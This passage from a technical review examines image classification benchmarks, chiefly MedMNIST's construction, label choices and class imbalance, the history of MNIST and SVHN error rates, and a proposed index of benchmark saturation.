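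A small convolutional network reached 95.1% accuracy on KMNIST, compared with 99.1% on MNIST. But the best method in the same paper reached 98.8% on KMNIST, which left little room for improvement from the start. The team's larger datasets are closer to the scholars' problem, and one has 3,832 different kanji, some with a single example. Ueki and Kojima describe competitions and many new methods for reading Kuzushiji in the following years, but they credit the progress to deep learning in general, so it is hard to tell how much KMNIST contributed.

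**Kannada-MNIST** contains handwritten digits in the script of Kannada, a language with nearly 60 million speakers, mostly in the Indian state of Karnataka, where these digits appear on number plates. Prabhu (2019) designed it to match MNIST in size and published the raw scans and scanner settings to avoid the uncertainties about how MNIST was made. Sixty-five volunteers in Bangalore each wrote 1,280 digits. When Prabhu split the digits at random into training and test sets, a network again scored over 99%, because the training set included every writer's style.

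He therefore divided the set by writer. The Kannada 0 is the same as the Western one, and the Kannada 3 and 7 resemble a Western 2, so he ranked the writers by how well a network trained on MNIST recognised these three digits. The eight writers with the worst results supplied the 10,000 test images, and the next 47 supplied the 60,000 training images. Accuracy fell to about 97%. It is unclear how much of the drop came from unfamiliar writers and how much from choosing the hardest ones, and results from eight people are weak evidence about the millions of others who write Kannada.

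Prabhu also collected 10,240 digits from eight volunteers in Redwood City, California, many of whom had never seen the script. The same network classified only 76% of these digits correctly. The volunteers used smaller paper and a different scanner, so their inexperience may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy. Prabhu concluded that both test sets are harder to generalise to than KMNIST. This seems right for the California set, but a similar small network scored about two points lower on KMNIST than on the Bangalore set.

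### What the successors kept

SVHN added street scenes, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST added new kinds of objects, and the other three added more characters. In all of them, a model still assigns one label from a fixed list to one small image, in which someone has already found and centered the object. For KMNIST, scholars drew boxes around the characters, and for Fashion-MNIST, professional photographers shot each product against a plain background. SVHN's full house numbers are an exception because the model has to find the digits itself. The cropped version removes that step, although the crops often contain parts of other digits.

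Giving each image a single label also restricts what the images can contain. A street photograph may show a dog, two cars and a shop sign, but the students who labeled CIFAR-10 rejected pictures with two equally prominent objects. In EMNIST, I and l can look identical. A reader would use the rest of the word to tell them apart, but the model receives only the one character, and choosing the other letter counts as an error.

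Finally, every test image belongs to a class that the model saw in training. For SVHN, this differs greatly from the original task, because 99 of every 100 patches from the detector were false alarms, and the workers removed them all. A model can score perfectly on the cropped digits without having to recognise that a window frame is not a 1. Researchers have partly made up for this by testing models trained on one dataset with images from another. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler note that SVHN is now also used to test whether models can detect images unlike those they were trained on.

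## MedMNIST: eighteen biomedical datasets in one small format

MedMNIST brought MNIST's format to medicine. Yang and colleagues took biomedical images, most of which other researchers had already published, shrank them to 28 by 28 pixels and gave each a label from a fixed list. They did the same with three-dimensional images, such as CT (computed tomography) scans, which are built from X-rays. They shrank these to 28 by 28 by 28 voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels.

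### What the collection is meant to test

MedMNIST was modelled on the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a benchmark in which programs outline organs and tumours in ten sets of scans. Each entry prepares the scans, trains one or more models, combines their outputs and cleans up the result. Yang and colleagues observed that in the winning entries the preparation, tuning and clean-up may have mattered more than the learning method. They wanted a benchmark for the learning method alone, so they prepared the images once, in the same way for everybody.

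The first version of MedMNIST was aimed at automated machine learning (AutoML), in which programs choose and tune a model without human help. Medical datasets differ in the kind of image, the number of examples and the question to be answered, so tuning a model by hand for each one takes a lot of work. Yang and colleagues therefore proposed running each AutoML program on all ten datasets with no manual adjustment.

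MedMNIST was also meant to help beginners. Medical image analysis draws on computer vision, imaging physics and clinical science, and few people start out knowing all three. A MedMNIST user needs no medical knowledge, because every dataset has the same format and numeric labels.

MedMNIST holds data preparation fixed, which is acceptable for comparing learning methods. But if preparation and tuning decide the results in practice, the benchmark measures the less important part of the system, and the best method on MedMNIST may not produce the best medical program.

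### How the team prepared the images

The procedure in the published version has five steps:

1. Choose sources with a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse and adapt the images. The team made two of the volumetric datasets, AdrenalMNIST3D and SynapseMNIST3D, itself.
2. Take over the source's labels, but merge or drop classes that are too hard to tell apart at the small size.
3. Keep the source's official training, validation and test sets if it has all three. If it has only training and validation sets, use the validation set for testing and divide the training set 9:1. If it has no split, divide the patients at random 7:1:2. (Auditors later found that DermaMNIST breaks this rule.)
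4. Crop some of the images to a central square, then resize everything to 28 pixels or voxels per side. The resizing method, cubic spline interpolation, fits smooth curves through the old pixels to estimate the new ones.
5. Save each dataset as one file with six lists: the images and the labels for training, validation and testing.

The table shows fourteen of the eighteen datasets. The other four are PneumoniaMNIST, AdrenalMNIST3D and two more sets of abdominal slices, OrganCMNIST and OrganSMNIST.

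| Dataset | Source images | Task | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Slides of colorectal cancer tissue | 9 tissue types | 107,180 |
| ChestMNIST | Chest X-rays of 30,805 patients | 14 yes-or-no findings | 112,120 |
| DermaMNIST | Magnified photographs of skin lesions | 7 diseases | 10,015 |
| OCTMNIST | Cross-section scans of the retina | 4 diagnoses | 109,309 |
| RetinaMNIST | Photographs of the back of the eye | 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 1,600 |
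| BreastMNIST | Breast ultrasound | Malignant or not | 780 |
| BloodMNIST | Blood cells under a microscope | 8 cell types | 17,092 |
| TissueMNIST | Kidney cells under a microscope | 8 cell types | 236,386 |
| OrganAMNIST | Horizontal slices of abdominal CT scans | 11 organs | 58,850 |
| OrganMNIST3D | The same CT scans, as volumes | 11 organs | 1,743 |
| NoduleMNIST3D | Lung nodules in chest CT scans | Probably benign or malignant | 1,633 |
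| FractureMNIST3D | Rib fractures in chest CT scans | 3 types of fracture | 1,370 |
| VesselMNIST3D | Shapes of blood vessels from 103 brain models | Healthy or aneurysm | 1,909 |
| SynapseMNIST3D | Electron microscopy of one rat neuron | Excitatory or inhibitory | 1,759 |

Sources give two totals for the volumetric images, 9,998 and 10,214. The correct total for the published version is 9,998, which is the sum of the six datasets in the paper. The 10,214 figure comes from the 2021 preprint by Yang and colleagues. NoduleMNIST3D accounts for the whole difference, with 526 test volumes in the preprint and 310 in the published paper. The corrected numbers also fit the stated 7:1:2 split much better. The team replaced a faulty NoduleMNIST3D file in April 2022, but the description in Yang and colleagues' data record kept the old total, which probably helped the error spread.

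Even 9,998 is now slightly too high. According to their release notes, Yang and colleagues later removed a few blank images from five datasets, two volumetric and three 2D. *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection* (Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2025) lists sizes for the 2D datasets that total 107 fewer images than the published 708,069. So few images will hardly change a score, but anyone who reproduces an old result should record which version they used.

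### What happens to one chest X-ray

The X-rays in ChestMNIST come from a hospital in Maryland, where radiologists examined them at full size and wrote reports. *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining* (Tayebi Arasteh, Misera and colleagues, 2024) describes how the makers of the source dataset turned these reports into labels. Their software searched each report for fourteen findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, and disregarded any that the radiologist had ruled out or was unsure of. Each X-ray therefore has fourteen yes-or-no labels taken from its report, and MedMNIST keeps them all.

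The source image is 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and the MedMNIST version is 28 by 28, so each new pixel covers a square of roughly 37 by 37 original pixels. If the X-ray shows 35 cm of the patient's body from side to side, that square is about 12.5 mm wide. A nodule 1 cm across is then smaller than a single pixel and appears only as a slight change of shade in one pixel or a few neighbouring ones. The label for "nodule" is still "yes", because the radiologist saw the nodule on the original.

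A low score on ChestMNIST is therefore hard to interpret. The model may have learned badly, or the small image may no longer show the finding. This matters less when comparing two methods, since both get the same images, but any lost detail limits how well every method can do, by an unknown amount.

The loss of resolution varies greatly between datasets. BreastMNIST has one pixel for every 319 in its source images, and PathMNIST has one for every 64. TissueMNIST's source images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so shrinking them to 28 by 28 changes little, but the team had already flattened seven slices of each cell into one by keeping the brightest value at each point.

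### How the questions changed

Yang and colleagues also simplified the classification task for some datasets. The breast ultrasound source has three classes: normal, benign and malignant. They judged this too hard at low resolution and combined normal and benign into one class. A model trained on BreastMNIST therefore does not learn to tell a healthy breast from one with a harmless lump, although clinicians would want to know which patients have a lump.

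The rib fracture source has four classes, but FractureMNIST3D omits segmental fractures, in which a rib is broken in two places. The team again gave low resolution as the reason, since each voxel is about 2.3 mm wide. A model trained on only the other three types would assign a segmental fracture to one of them.

Experts rated each lung nodule in the source dataset from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to be malignant. MedMNIST turned these ratings into a yes-or-no label by grouping 1 with 2 and 4 with 5, and left out every nodule rated 3. The omitted nodules are the ones experts could not decide on, and probably the ones where a second opinion would help most. A model is therefore likely to score higher on NoduleMNIST3D than it would on all the nodules in the source.

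Other gaps come from the sources of the data. All the cells in BloodMNIST are from people without infection or blood disease, so the dataset can test whether a model sorts normal cells but not whether it recognises leukaemia. SynapseMNIST3D contains the synapses of a single neuron from one adult rat, split at random, so its test set can't show whether a model would work on another animal. TissueMNIST has a similar limit because its images come from only three kidney specimens.

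Yang and colleagues warn that "this dataset is NOT intended for clinical use", because images this small may no longer show the signs of a disease. The warning is justified, but image size is only part of the reason. Larger versions of the images would still leave out the nodules rated 3 and blood cells from sick people.

### The first baselines

The 2021 baselines include ResNets with 18 and 50 layers and three AutoML tools. Auto-sklearn searches among standard statistical methods, AutoKeras searches among neural networks, and Google AutoML Vision is a commercial service whose workings are not public. The table shows each method's average scores over the twelve flat and six volumetric datasets. For the volumetric datasets, it includes only the ResNets with ordinary three-dimensional filters.

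| Method | Flat: AUC | Flat: accuracy | Volumes: AUC | Volumes: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.922 | 81.9% | 0.849 | 76.7% |
| ResNet-18, images enlarged to 224 | 0.925 | 82.1% | not tested | not tested |
| ResNet-50 | 0.920 | 81.6% | 0.863 | 78.0% |
| ResNet-50, images enlarged to 224 | 0.923 | 82.1% | not tested | not tested |
| auto-sklearn | 0.878 | 72.2% | 0.815 | 76.5% |
| AutoKeras | 0.917 | 81.3% | 0.763 | 73.7% |
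| Google AutoML Vision | 0.927 | 80.9% | not tested | not tested |

For the rows marked 224, the team enlarged the 28-pixel images to 224 pixels, which adds no detail. These results therefore don't show whether sharper images would help. Researchers could study that question on this collection only after the larger MedMNIST+ images came out.

On the flat images, auto-sklearn was about nine points behind the next method in accuracy. It receives each image as a list of numbers, with no information about which pixels are neighbours, whereas the ResNets' filters work on neighbouring pixels. But on the volumes auto-sklearn came close to the ResNets, and it had the highest accuracy on NoduleMNIST3D and AdrenalMNIST3D. These datasets have only about 1,200 training examples each, which may be too few for a neural network to benefit from its design.

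Classifying the volumes may also require less three-dimensional information than their format suggests, at least for organs. Yang and colleagues trained a two-dimensional ResNet-18 on the horizontal slices of OrganAMNIST and tested it on OrganMNIST3D. It got 90.7% right, the same as the ResNet-18 with three-dimensional filters. When they trained it on slices seen from the side, it got 69.7%.

The tools also ran under different limits on search and training. Auto-sklearn could search for two to six hours on each 2D dataset, AutoKeras tried 20 networks and trained each for 20 passes through the data, and Google's service had one to four hours of computing on Google's machines. The ResNets trained for 100 passes. The table therefore compares the tools under the settings used in 2021, and AutoKeras in particular might have done better with longer training.

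### Why 94.7% on ChestMNIST means little

Yang and colleagues chose accuracy as one of their two measures partly because they judged the datasets to have "no severe class imbalance". ChestMNIST is clearly an exception, and the smallest ResNet's 94.7% accuracy on it is no better than a program could score without using the images.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues list how often each finding occurs in the source. Infiltration is the most common, with 19,894 cases, and hernia the rarest, with 227. The fourteen counts add up to 81,176 positive labels. With 112,120 images and fourteen labels each, there are 1,569,680 labels in all, so a program that always answers "absent" has an accuracy of

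1 − 81,176 / 1,569,680 = 0.948

None of the seven baselines did better than this. Google's tool and one of the ResNets matched it at 0.948, the other three ResNets scored 0.947, AutoKeras 0.937 and auto-sklearn 0.779. The calculation uses the whole source, not just the test images, so the figure for the test set may differ slightly, but the proportions seem to be nearly the same in every part of the dataset.

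The models had still learned something, since the ResNets' AUC of about 0.77 is well above chance. Accuracy did not show this because, with a cut-off of 0.5, a model hardly ever predicts "present" for a rare finding.

A model can also have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms when a finding is rare. Suppose a model flags 90% of the hernias in the source and 10% of the other X-rays, which would mean a high AUC. It would correctly flag about 204 X-rays and wrongly flag about 11,200, or 55 false alarms for every hernia found. Neither of MedMNIST's two measures shows whether that is acceptable, which depends on what happens after an alarm.

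In *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers*, Mosquera, Ferrer and colleagues (2021) reviewed the literature and found that researchers tended to use measures dominated by the majority class, even on very unbalanced data. Their experiments on two large X-ray datasets confirmed that popular measures can hide poor results on the rarer class. They also found that few studies checked calibration, which means checking whether findings that a model gives an 80% probability are present 80% of the time. The standard MedMNIST scores don't measure calibration either.

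How far the claim about imbalance holds for the other datasets can be read from a measure that Doerrich and colleagues calculated for all the flat ones. If the k classes make up shares p₁ to pₖ of the images, the measure is

E = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

It equals 1 when all classes are the same size and approaches 0 when one class contains nearly all the images. PathMNIST, BloodMNIST and the three organ datasets have values from 0.93 to 0.99, so the claim is fair for them. Most of the others have values between 0.8 and 0.9 in their training sets, but DermaMNIST has 0.58 and ChestMNIST 0.26.

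Two datasets have more balanced classes in the test set than in the training set. In OCTMNIST, balance rises from 0.84 to 1.00, so the four test classes are exactly equal in size. In PneumoniaMNIST, it rises from 0.82 to 0.95, as the split changes from about 74:26 to 63:37. A model that has learned to favour the more common classes will lose some accuracy on these test sets, even if it ranks the images well.

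The volumes have the same problem. VesselMNIST3D has 1,694 healthy segments and 215 with an aneurysm, so always answering "healthy" would be right about 88.7% of the time. Four of the eight methods the team tried were less accurate than that. One, a version of ResNet-50, had an accuracy of 85.8% but an AUC of 0.912, so it ranked the vessels well and would mainly have needed a better cut-off.

### Why BreastMNIST can't rank the methods

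BreastMNIST is more balanced but has only 156 test images, so the confidence interval for the best baseline's accuracy includes the accuracy of every other baseline except auto-sklearn. Each image accounts for 0.64 percentage points, more than the gap between the top two methods, ResNet-18 with 86.3% and Google's tool with 86.1%.

The ranking of methods was unstable across the two rounds of baselines. In 2020, ResNet-18 on enlarged images had the highest accuracy on BreastMNIST, 87.8%. A year later the same kind of network scored 83.3%, a difference of seven images, and came fourth. The team's changes to its code and resizing may explain part of the drop, but a ranking that depends on such details is not much help in choosing a method.

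The share of cancers that a model finds matters most to patients, but the evidence for it is even weaker. Doerrich and colleagues give BreastMNIST a balance of 0.84, which for two classes means a split of about 73:27, so the test set has about 42 malignant scans. If a model finds 80% of them, the 95% confidence interval is about ±12 points. A program that never diagnoses cancer would be right about 73% of the time, so the baselines' accuracies of 80% to 86% are only about 7 to 13 points better.

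Some researchers also have doubts about the images. *Towards Democratising Low-Data Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports that one training image is identical to a test image but has the opposite label, though it keeps both. *Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Biomedical Data* excludes BreastMNIST because of reported inconsistencies in its source.

### What an average over twelve tasks means

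Yang and colleagues encourage users to compare methods by their average scores, arguing that these still reflect performance despite the large differences between datasets. Averaging discourages researchers from reporting only the datasets on which their method did well. It also rewards methods that work on many kinds of image, as a decathlon-style benchmark is meant to do.

The average accuracy depends heavily on which datasets it includes. Google's tool had the highest accuracy on five of the twelve flat datasets, counting a tie on ChestMNIST, yet came sixth of seven on average because it scored 72.8% on PathMNIST, where the ResNets scored about 90%. Without PathMNIST, its average rises to 81.6%, which puts it first, just ahead of the larger ResNet on enlarged images at 81.5%. PathMNIST's test images come from a different clinical centre from the training images, so the low score may be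 an important weakness. But the average would mislead someone who wants a tool for data from a single hospital, and who could still reasonably prefer Google's.

Organ recognition also makes up a quarter of the average, because OrganAMNIST, OrganCMNIST and OrganSMNIST show the same organs from the same 201 CT scans, seen from three directions. ChestMNIST hardly affects the ranking of methods because almost all of them score close to 95% on it.

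The small test sets add noise to the average accuracy because every dataset has the same weight, from BreastMNIST with 156 test images to TissueMNIST with 47,280. If the test images are independent, the confidence interval for an average accuracy near 82% is about ±0.7 points, mostly because of BreastMNIST and RetinaMNIST. All the methods except auto-sklearn are within 1.2 points of one another.

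Differences in training can change accuracy by more than the gap between ResNet-18 and Google's tool. Doerrich and colleagues trained their own ResNet-18 on the same twelve datasets at 28 by 28 pixels and got an average accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 81.9% for Yang and colleagues. The baselines are therefore good evidence that auto-sklearn is a poor choice for two-dimensional images, but weak evidence about how the other methods rank.

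RetinaMNIST's five classes are grades of severity, but accuracy ignores their order. Classifying a patient with the most severe disease as healthy counts the same as placing that patient one grade too low. *Multitask Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Images* (2025) points out that a model needs a different training objective to take the order into account. The 2021 ResNets used the ordinary classification objective, which ignores it.

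A public Kaggle competition replaces the plain average with the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Low scores reduce it more than they reduce the plain average. A model with 95% on one task and 50% on another has a plain average of 72.5% but a harmonic mean of 65.5%. *A Shared-Backbone Approach for Multi-Task MedMNIST Classification* (2026) explains that a single model for eleven of the datasets therefore can't score well if it neglects BreastMNIST, with 546 training images, in favour of TissueMNIST, with 165,466. The harmonic mean discourages such neglect, but it gives even more influence to the small and difficult datasets, whose scores are the least certain. For most readers, the separate scores with their intervals are more useful than either average.

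### MedMNIST as a tool for teaching and first tests

These limitations matter little when MedMNIST is used for teaching, which was one of its original purposes. ChestMNIST's 94.7% is even a useful example for students. The eighteen datasets together take up about 706 megabytes, and a student can load any of them with two lines of code. A program written for one dataset can run on another after changing a name, so students soon meet problems that MNIST doesn't have, such as rare classes, several labels per image and very small training sets.

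The case for using MedMNIST to try out new methods is also fairly strong. A researcher can test a new network on twelve kinds of image in the time that one full-size medical dataset might take, and drop it early if it fails on all of them. Doerrich and colleagues found that models ranked in largely the same order at different image sizes, which supports this use. Researchers now also use the collection to compare foundation models, as in *Rethinking Foundation Models for Medical Image Classification through a Benchmark Study* (2025). These models are trained on very broad data and then adapted to particular tasks.

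A good result at this stage is a reason to try harder tests. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, a 2026 study of small networks on seven of the datasets, describes MedMNIST as a useful controlled benchmark that can't replace external validation, or testing on data from an institution that supplied none of the training data. The study also couldn't compare results across patient groups, because the benchmark doesn't include the necessary information.

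Because MedMNIST requires no medical knowledge, users can also misread its labels. BreastMNIST labels normal and benign images "positive" and malignant ones "negative", the reverse of medical usage. This doesn't affect the AUC, but a student who uses standard software to calculate the share of positives that the model finds will get the share of women without cancer whom it correctly clears, and may mistake it for the share of cancers detected. Users can check for such problems with the files Yang and colleagues provide, which trace every small image back to the original in its source dataset.

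## Published scores over time: falling error and saturation

MNIST's makers built the dataset to compare their own programs, and in 1995 they published a comparison of eleven classifiers. Their paper was unusual in reporting speed, training time and memory alongside errors.

### The 1995 comparison

The table shows nine of the eleven methods that LeCun and colleagues tested on the 10,000 test digits.

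| Method | How it classifies a digit | Preparation of the digits | Memory | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Weighted sum of the pixels for each class | Straightened | 0.016 MB | 8.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | Vote of the three most similar training images | Straightened | 12 MB | 2.4% |
| LeNet-1 | Convolutional network with about 3,000 adjustable numbers | Shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels | 0.012 MB | 1.7% |
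| Fully connected network | 300 units that each take in every pixel | Straightened | 0.49 MB | 1.6% |
| LeNet-4 | Convolutional network with about 17,000 adjustable numbers | Centred only | 0.068 MB | 1.1% |
| Tangent distance | Nearest neighbours, with a distance that disregards small shifts, rotations and changes in line thickness | Shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels | 25 MB | 1.1% |
| Soft margin classifier | Boundary as far as possible from the examples of both classes (an early support vector machine) | Not stated | 11 MB | 1.1% |
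| LeNet-5 | Convolutional network with about 60,000 adjustable numbers | Centred, with distorted copies added for training | 0.24 MB | 0.9% |
| Boosted LeNet-4 | Sum of the scores of three LeNet-4 networks | Distorted copies added for training | 0.21 MB | 0.7% |

The other two methods replaced the last layer of LeNet-4 with a more elaborate classifier, and both had an error rate of 1.1%.

In boosting, each network learns from the failures of the earlier ones. The team trained the first LeNet-4 in the usual way, the second on an even mix of digits the first had got right and wrong, and the third on digits about which the first two disagreed. A network with an error rate of about 1% makes too few mistakes to supply enough training data for this, so the team generated more digits by distorting the originals.

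Five of the eleven methods tied at 1.1% error, but they differed greatly in speed, memory use and training time. LeNet-4 took 0.03 seconds to classify a digit on a workstation of the time, while tangent distance and the soft margin classifier each took 2 seconds. Tangent distance also needed more than 300 times as much memory as LeNet-4, because it stored the training images. But it needed no training, while LeNet-4 took 14 days to train and the boosted version took 35. LeCun and colleagues noted that customers hardly care about training time.

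The team also measured what share of the digits each program had to reject to lower the error rate on the rest to 0.5%. LeNet-4 had to reject 1.8% and the boosted version only 0.5%. One of the two modified LeNet-4s had the same error rate as the original but had to reject only 1.4%, so it was better at identifying doubtful cases.

The soft margin result was perhaps the most surprising. The classifier matched LeNet-4 even though, unlike the convolutional networks, it had no information about which pixels are neighbours. It would have done just as well with the pixels of every image scrambled in the same way.

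The error rates in the table aren't directly comparable, because the digits were prepared differently for different methods. Straightening the digits alone lowered the linear classifier's error rate from 12.0%, the figure on MNIST's download page, to 8.4%. LeNet-5 was larger than LeNet-4 and also trained on distorted copies, so it is unclear from the table which change lowered the error rate from 1.1% to 0.9%.

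LeCun and colleagues called boosted LeNet-4 "clearly the best". It misclassified 20 fewer digits than LeNet-5, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent, so "probably the best" would have been safer. LeCun and colleagues also estimated that people get 0.2% of digits wrong, which is less than a third of boosted LeNet-4's error rate.

### MNIST from 70 errors to about 13

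The next table shows the lowest published error rates on MNIST over time. Most of the figures come from lists in three papers: *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (Keysers, 2007), *Efficient-CapsNet* (Mazzia, Salvetti and Chiaberge, 2021), and *No Routing Needed Between Capsules* (Byerly, Kalganova and Dear, 2020), whose final score dates from a 2021 revision. The 2020 result is from *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2020).

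| Year | Method | Error rate | Wrong digits in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Three boosted LeNet-4 networks | 0.7% | 70 |
| 2002 | Support vector machine with shifted copies of key examples | 0.56% | 56 |
| 2003 | Convolutional network trained on warped copies | 0.42% | 42 |
| 2006 | Majority vote of four earlier systems | 0.35% | 35 |
| 2012 | Committee of 35 convolutional networks | 0.23% | 23 |
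| 2013 | Committee trained with DropConnect, which randomly disables connections | 0.21% | 21 |
| 2018 | Committee of 30 randomly designed networks | 0.18% | 18 |
| 2020 | Nine networks in three groups of three, best case | 0.09% | 9 |
| 2021 | Committee of networks with three branches | 0.13% | 13 |

The early gains are large enough to be fairly certain, but by 2006 some gains were too small for that. Keysers compared four leading systems with error rates of 0.63%, 0.56%, 0.54% and 0.42%. He drew many random samples from the test digits, allowing repeats, and counted how often one system beat another. This method, called bootstrapping, takes into account which digits each system got wrong.

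The first three systems were statistically indistinguishable. The fourth, the convolutional network, was significantly better than two of them, but the probability that it was better than the 0.54% system was only 92%. The four systems made different mistakes, and only eight digits were misclassified by all four, so Keysers calculated the error rate of a majority vote. The resulting 0.35% had a 94% probability of being a real improvement on the best single system. This score was hypothetical because, for two of the systems, he knew which digits they had misclassified but not which labels they had assigned.

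After 2012, only the change from 18 wrong digits to 9 is larger than the uncertainty of a single score. An error rate of 0.18% has a 95% confidence interval of about 18 ± 8 wrong digits, which includes both the 23 wrong digits reported in 2012 and the 13 reported in 2021.

The scores in the last two rows also depend on how the researchers chose their committees. Byerly and colleagues trained six sets of 32 networks and scored every possible committee within each set on the test digits. Of the roughly 26 billion committees, 248 reached 99.87% accuracy. Their better networks averaged about 99.77% individually. An and colleagues saved each network when its test accuracy peaked during training, then combined the groups that did best on the test set. The best combination reached 99.91%, compared with an average of 99.81%, or 19 errors, when they combined groups at random.

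Both records are therefore the best of many attempts on the same digits, and a researcher choosing a committee without seeing the test labels should expect a somewhat worse score. Keysers had already warned in 2006 that MNIST's lack of a validation set encouraged "training on the testing data". One of the four systems he discussed avoided this, because its settings were all chosen on the smaller set of postal digits and it was scored on MNIST only once.

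These doubts may explain why current methods are usually credited with 99.87% accuracy, although *Bayesian perspectives for quantum states and application to ab initio quantum chemistry* (2025) still cites an error rate of 0.09% (99.91% accuracy) as the lowest reported. The difference hardly matters in practice, because some of the digits that programs still misread are ambiguous. Keysers pointed out that a program might be marked correct on such a digit for matching a label that most people would reject. All 96 of Byerly and colleagues' better networks misread the same five digits. Mazzia and colleagues concluded that further improvements in the score "have no significant meaning".

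Some researchers have instead returned to efficiency, which was already a concern in 1995. Mazzia and colleagues built a network with 161,000 parameters that averaged 0.26% error over 30 training runs. CapsNet, a well-known network from 2017, had a published error rate of 0.25% but was about 42 times as large. When the team trained CapsNet themselves, they got 0.36%. The smaller network is an advance in efficiency that would not show up in a list of record error rates.

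### SVHN up to and past the human estimate

On Street View House Numbers, the best baseline in 2011 had an error rate of 9.4%, compared with an estimated 2.0% for people. Programs closed that gap in about two years. *Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to House Numbers Digit Classification* (Chintala and LeCun, 2012) reduced the error to 4.9%. Its network learned its filters for the task and passed features from several stages to the final classifier.

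The next year, *Maxout Networks* (2013) reported 2.47% error, and DropConnect reached 1.94%. The survey *Object Recognition Using Deep Neural Networks* (2014) lists DropConnect's 98.06% accuracy directly above the human accuracy of 98%. The difference is about 16 of the 26,032 test digits, much less than the statistical uncertainty. Because the human figure was also a rough estimate, it was unclear whether programs had passed human accuracy in 2013 or only matched it.

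Error rates kept falling, but more slowly. *Batch-normalized Maxout Network in Network* (2015) reached 1.81%, and *Lets keep it simple* (2016) lists a wide residual network at 1.64%. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) reported 0.99%, or about 258 wrong digits, using a method that looks for network weights where small changes do little harm to the fit. This error rate is half the estimated human rate, so it is much better evidence than the earlier scores that programs read these small crops more accurately than people do.

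The training data varied here too. *Lets keep it simple* trained its network on only the standard training digits, without altered copies. The 0.99% network was trained with altered copies, and the extra set made its training data eight times as large. With the same data and network but ordinary training, the error rate was 1.14%, so the new method accounts for only 0.15 points of the improvement over earlier work. *FAM* (2023) did not reach 0.99%, but its setup differed from the original, so this is weak evidence against the record.

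### Vision-language models

Scores for general vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, are hard to find for MNIST, SVHN and MedMNIST. The closest evidence is from *Lost in the Hype* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 open vision-language models, all adapted to medicine, on three sets of medical images. Two of the sets, of breast ultrasound and children's chest X-rays, are the sources of BreastMNIST and PneumoniaMNIST, but the paper did not use MedMNIST's small versions of the images.

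The medical models generally performed worse than the average of 23 ordinary image classifiers, despite being far larger and trained on far more data. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues attached a small classifier to each layer of each model and measured how well it could identify the disease from that layer. Some models lost information while processing the image. In others, the last layer still contained useful information, but the model's written answer did not match it.

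The largest of these models had 34 billion parameters, and none was among the strongest commercial systems, so the results are weak evidence of what those systems can do. But they show that a large, general-purpose model can still score poorly on a narrow classification task.

### Measuring saturation

Deciding when a benchmark has stopped separating the best models requires a rule. The index that Akhtar and colleagues proposed in 2026 compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the uncertainty in their scores. For an accuracy s on n test examples, they define the standard error as

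SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / √n)

This differs from the usual formula in dividing by √n instead of n, so 10,000 test images count as only 100. They made this choice because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen examples to several hundred thousand, and the usual formula would have let the largest ones dominate. If s₁ is the best score and s₅ the fifth-best, then

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

S = exp(−R²)

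S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

Five published MNIST accuracies provide an example: 99.91% (An and colleagues), 99.87% (Byerly and colleagues), 99.84% (Mazzia and colleagues), 99.83% (*Stochastic Optimization of Plain Convolutional Neural Networks with Simple methods*, 2020), and 99.82% (the 2018 committee). The gap between first and fifth is 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.52 points. R is therefore 0.17 and S is 0.97, which is very high saturation.

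The same calculation also rates MNIST as very highly saturated in 1995, the year of its first comparison, even though researchers later eliminated more than four-fifths of the remaining errors. The five best error rates in 1995 were 0.7%, 0.9% and three of 1.1%, which give an S of 0.91.

With the usual standard error, S is about 0.0001 for 1995 and 0.05 for the recent results. This version shows the change over time, but it still puts MNIST in the "low saturation" category, even though the recent gap is only 1.7 standard errors, too small to be significant at the usual 95% level. The categories therefore depend heavily on how the formula counts test examples. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the usual formula for their own data, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order, but only 18% remained in the same category. The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks than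 for deciding whether one is saturated.

Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Age and test set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years, although this trend alone was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated, but this is partly a result of the formula, because a larger test set reduces the standard error, which lowers S.

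Keeping the test set private made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did this, too few to draw a firm conclusion. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice did not reduce saturation either. Heavily cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the association was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the benchmarks' age. All 60 benchmarks consist of text, so the findings may not apply to images.

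A high S also doesn't mean that models have mastered the task, because the formula doesn't measure how close the scores are to 100%. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied the index to several kinds of task and found that the saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores, but most writing benchmarks were saturated well below the maximum. Majumdar attributes the lower writing scores to prompts that leave out information about what the reader wants, which prevents any model from determining the preferred answer with certainty.

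Some newer benchmarks have saturated quickly. Akhtar and colleagues cite HumanEval, a set of programming problems from 2021 on which the best systems soon had nearly identical scores.

### Why scores rose and whether the gains carry over

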